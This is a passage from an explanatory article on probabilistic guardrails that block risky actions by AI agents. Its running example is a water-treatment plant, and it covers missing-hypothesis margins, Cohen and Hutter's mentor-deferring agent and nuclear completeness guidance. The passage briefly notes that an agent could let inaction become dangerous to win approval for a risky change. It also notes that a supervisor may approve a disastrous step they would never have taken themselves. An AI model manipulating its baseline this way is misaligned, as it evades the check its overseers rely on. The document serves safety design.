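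Keeping a harm probability, as Bengio and colleagues do, is simpler. Each hypothesis can then add at most its own posterior to the mean, so one with a posterior of one in a billion can't control the decision. But one illness counts the same as a million. A builder can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold C for each level of severity, with a much lower C for the worst harms. The missing-mass margin would then also need a much smaller η for those harms.

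### Matching the rule to the coverage

The worst-case rule is attractive when the builder can list every hypothesis. For example, the pumps may have only a few possible wiring arrangements, and an engineer can write them all down. The rule then protects the plant even when the true hypothesis is in the minority, while the mean may not.

It also tolerates errors in the weights. The mean would fall below C if the score for T4 were too low by a factor of four, but with α = 0.003, T4 would stay in the credible set even if its score were too low by a factor of ten. In exchange, the builder has to accept more false alarms.

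When coverage is doubtful, the mean with a margin is easier to defend than a worst-case estimate. It depends on one stated limit, and an assessor can ask where that limit came from. If the limit is somewhat too low, the bound is wrong by at most the same amount. A worst-case estimate of 0.005 sounds safer than it is because of its name, and its error isn't bounded in this way.

A builder willing to accept the extra caution could block an action if either rule rejects it. The worst-case rule could then block the change if T4 is on the list, even at a weight too low for the mean to block it. If T4 is missing, the worst-case rule would approve the change and only the margin could block it, so the combination still fails if the limit on η is too low.

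| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Accurate weights and very little missing mass | Falls sharply when an alarming hypothesis is missing |
| Mean with a margin for missing mass, or contamination on outcomes | A limit on the missing mass from outside the sampler, well below C | Blocks everything if the limit reaches C, and can approve a dangerous action if the limit is too low |
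| Upper quantile | Hazards with more total weight than the tail it ignores | Ignores a lighter hazard even when it is on the list |
| Tail average | Missing mass much smaller than the tail | Magnifies the effect of missing mass, by up to 20 times for a 5% tail |
| Worst case over a credible set | The true hypothesis on the list and a small enough α | One absent hypothesis can remove the protection, and one false alarm can block an action |
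| Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood on sampled hypotheses | Every important hypothesis among the draws | Cannot reach an absent hypothesis at any radius |
| Total variation neighbourhood on an enlarged class | An added hypothesis that predicts harm, and a radius no smaller than the missing mass | The restricted version excludes the added hypothesis, and a large radius blocks everything |

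## Deciding whether to act when coverage cannot be shown

At the water-treatment plant, the missing-mass margin can push the upper limit on harm above C even when every listed hypothesis predicts very little harm. The guardrail then has identified no specific danger in the configuration change, but it can't show that the change is safe either. It can abstain and leave the configuration alone, switch to a safe default chosen in advance, ask a human, or let the agent try a smaller or reversible step first.

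Each of these options can fail. Abstaining is a poor choice if the plant urgently needs the change. A human who has never thought of T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, may approve the change. A smaller step helps only if the unknown harm shrinks with the step. A reversible step helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, because restoring the old setting does not recover contaminated water that has already left the plant.

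### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case reasoning with a human who can take over. The agent is a reinforcement learner whose hypotheses are world-models that predict the next observation and reward after each action. It adds world-models to a set in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

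At the plant, the first three hypotheses have a total weight of 0.97, so an agent with β = 0.95 would ignore T4 and one with β = 0.98 would include it. Suppose leaving the configuration alone is worth 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, while changing it is worth 0.60 under T1, T2 and T3 but only 0.05 under T4. The agent with β = 0.95 makes the change, and the one with β = 0.98 leaves the configuration alone.

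Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It hands over control if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. If an engineer could achieve 0.58 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the second agent has a 4% chance of handing over at that step. A larger possible gain would make it hand over more often.

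The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and consider an exception hypothesis that matches the true world-model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can separate the two, so their odds stay at the prior odds, c. The truth's posterior is also unlikely to fall far below its prior, by the same argument as for the worst-case rule. With β close enough to 1, the exception hypothesis stays in the set, and every action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action or, if they all have a worst-case value of zero, hands over to the mentor. This gives

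P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × P(truth))

Suppose the truth has a prior of 0.03 and the exception takes ten more bits to describe, so c is about 0.001. To keep the chance of failure below 10%, β has to be about 0.999997. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make P(truth) much larger.

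The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens, but it assumes that the true world-model is in the class. The class must also contain every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory, and checking for E must take little enough of both that the exception hypothesis stays within that limit. The true rewards must always exceed some small positive number. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E, so it protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one.

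### What the mentor adds

A guardrail that gives weight to exception hypotheses can block everything new. If the engineer, acting as mentor, makes the change and the reward continues, that result refutes the exception that predicted zero reward, and the agent can then use the new setting. Combining the listed hypotheses more cautiously can't produce this evidence.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it handing over to the mentor falls towards zero. Their coin example shows that the agent does more than copy the mentor, who chooses heads or tails at random. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. However, these results put no bound on how long this takes, so a plant manager could not use them to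 predict how many times the agent would need help.

The mentor chooses an action rather than approving a proposed one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though the same person would never have caused it by accident. An engineer who doesn't know about T4 might approve the agent's change to a setting she would have had no reason to touch herself. A guardrail that asks for help should therefore ask her what she would do, or what the setting controls, before showing her the agent's proposal.

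If T4 is true but missing from the class, the theorem no longer applies. The mechanism might still work, because "T1, except that this change is disastrous" is a listed hypothesis with an exception added. If the exception takes ten extra bits, the resulting hypothesis has a weight of about 0.0006, and an agent with β = 0.9995 would include it and refuse to go first. But a sampler could easily miss thousands of such exceptions. It would be more reliable to hard-code into the guardrail a requirement that a human carry out the first change of every new kind. That first change should be a safe trial, since the human could contaminate the water as easily as the agent could.

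Cohen's later work with Bengio kept the caution but replaced reward with a probability of harm. It also moved the check outside the agent, so it could apply to agents of any design. The guarantee for their worst-case rule does not rely on a mentor, and the 2026 design, which Cohen also co-wrote, drops the worst-case set too. These changes make the check easier to attach to an existing system, but someone else has to decide what to do when it rejects an action.

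### When refusing is also dangerous

Where abstaining is itself risky, Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a cautious fallback. Suppose a chlorine pump at the plant is drifting, and leaving the configuration alone has a 0.20 probability of causing harm within a day. The operators could also close the outlet and supply the town from a storage tank, as they have done 60 times without harm. Whichever hypothesis is true, listed or not, 60 harmless uses put its harm probability for that step below about 0.05, with 95% confidence. With a missing mass of 0.03, the options compare as follows:

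| Option | Average harm on the list | Highest harm assumed under missing hypotheses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the configuration alone | 0.20 | 1 | 0.224 |
| Make the change | 0.00175 | 1 | 0.0317 |
| Supply from the storage tank | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.0054 |

A fixed threshold of C = 0.01 would block the change. If the software then did nothing, the town would face the largest risk in the table. The 2026 rule's decision depends on its baseline. With inaction as the baseline, the rule would approve the change, because the change's log-odds of harm are about 2.0 below those of inaction even at the least favourable limits. With the storage tank as the baseline and a margin of m = 1, the rule would block the change, because its log-odds of harm could exceed the tank's by about 2.1.

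The tank has the lowest limit mainly because the operators have used it so often. A good default is familiar, and somebody has tested it before the emergency. Using the tank also gives the engineers time to investigate, but only until it runs low. The builder should set the baseline before the agent acts. Otherwise, an agent could let inaction become dangerous and then win approval for a risky change.

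### A worked assessment record

This invented record brings together the evidence an assessor needs for one decision about the original configuration change. There is no pump fault, and T4 is missing from the list. The guardrail adds the margin for missing mass to the average harm and rejects any action for which the total exceeds C = 0.01.

| Item | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Engineers wrote 20 known shared-setting failures from other plants in the guardrail's language, and all had priors above zero | Other kinds of failure may be impossible to express |
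| Draws | Two samplers built on different language models gave 1,000 draws each, and no hypothesis put the harm above 0.005 | Both may have the same blind spot |
| Harm search | It found 18 of 20 hazards withheld from its training, but nothing that raised the average above C | People had already thought of those 20 |
| Predictive checks | The tail probability for alarms was 0.42 | The logs contain no change to this setting |
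| Missing mass | 0.010, of which 0.008 comes from 1,000 simulated plants and 0.002 is an allowance for gaps in the prior | The simulated plants may lack a hidden link to the pumps, and the 0.002 is a judgement |
| Decision | The upper limit is 0.0117, so reject the change and run a trial with the pumps disconnected | The trial may not reproduce the real wiring |

The break-even missing mass is about 0.0083. A different figure can therefore reverse the decision while every other entry stays the same:

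| Assumed missing mass | Upper limit on average harm | Decision | Simulated plants needed to support the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00275 | Approve | About 6,000, each with a missing mass below 0.0005 |
| 0.010 | 0.0117 | Reject | 1,000, each below 0.005, plus the allowance of 0.002 |
| 0.03 | 0.0317 | Reject | About 120, each below 0.005 |

The first and last rows make no allowance for gaps in the prior. If T4 has 3% of the posterior, an assessor who assumed a missing mass of 0.001 would approve a change with an average harm of 0.0287. An assessor who assumed 0.03 would block it, but she would also block every other action whose harm under missing hypotheses nobody could bound. The record should therefore give the source of the missing-mass figure, and the assessor should choose the figure before seeing which decision it produces.

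The trial could legitimately change the decision. Suppose 80% of the missing mass (this figure is also a judgement) belongs to hypotheses under which the pumps would respond in the trial 95% of the time. If the pumps don't respond, the missing mass falls from 0.010 to about 0.0024 and the upper limit falls to about 0.0042, so the guardrail can approve the change. If they do respond, the engineers have found the problem without harming anyone.

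### How nuclear regulators treat gaps in a risk model

Nuclear engineers call this problem *completeness uncertainty*. A *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) maps combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often they will occur. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for the uncertainty due to risks that the model leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still listed this version of the guidance, known as NUREG-1855, as the latest revision in August 2026.

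The guidance separates known gaps from unknown ones. An operator who knows that the model omits something can extend the model, show that the omission cannot matter, or restrict the proposed change to what the model covers. For example, if the model leaves out accidents during shutdown, the change must not affect equipment that would be needed in such an accident. Restricting the change this way is more careful than just making it smaller, because it also limits which systems the change can reach. At the water plant, an engineer could physically isolate the dosing pumps from the control network before the agent changed anything.

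To show that an omission doesn't matter, an analyst can argue that the event is physically impossible, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert, or put an upper limit on its risk. A limit for a fire might assume that every piece of equipment in the room fails and that nobody puts the fire out. The analyst has to document the basis for each criterion. Several of the detailed rules would suit a guardrail's record:

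- An omitted accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all the omitted sequences together less than 5%. The combined limit stops an analyst from splitting a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore.
- A component that is very unlikely to fail can normally be left out, but the numerical test for this does not apply to a component shared between systems. A setting shared with the dosing pumps would be a similar case.
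- When a sequence involves several human errors, their joint probability should not go below 10⁻⁵ without a detailed study of how one error might make another more likely. A similar floor would rule out figures like the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the chatbot example.
- Meeting the design requirements is not enough to dismiss a hazard, and analysts should walk through the plant to confirm its layout. Drawings that omitted the link to the pumps could mislead both the guardrail and its assessor, whereas someone who traced the cables might discover T4.

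These methods work only for gaps that somebody has noticed. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins and other protections outside the model, and they recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Their approach avoids false precision because it does not require an estimate of the missing mass, but it is harder to apply to a guardrail that must decide automatically within seconds. A guardrail's builder could reasonably combine the two, using a stated missing-mass figure for the automatic decision and physical protections in case the figure is wrong.

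### Guardrail prototypes so far

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues on LawZero's design has no experimental section. Its future work includes empirical tests of the step that separates claims from facts and of the predictor's caution, and safety cases for agents built around the predictor. Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is feasible only for very simple classes of world-models. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did a reinforcement learner more harm than good.

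The exploding bandit is the closest published test of the rejection rules, but no hypothesis was missing from it. SafePred improved an agent's success rate on more realistic tasks. However, it relies on a language model's forecasts of consequences rather than a posterior over explicit hypotheses, so an assessor can't get a missing-mass figure for the record from its results.
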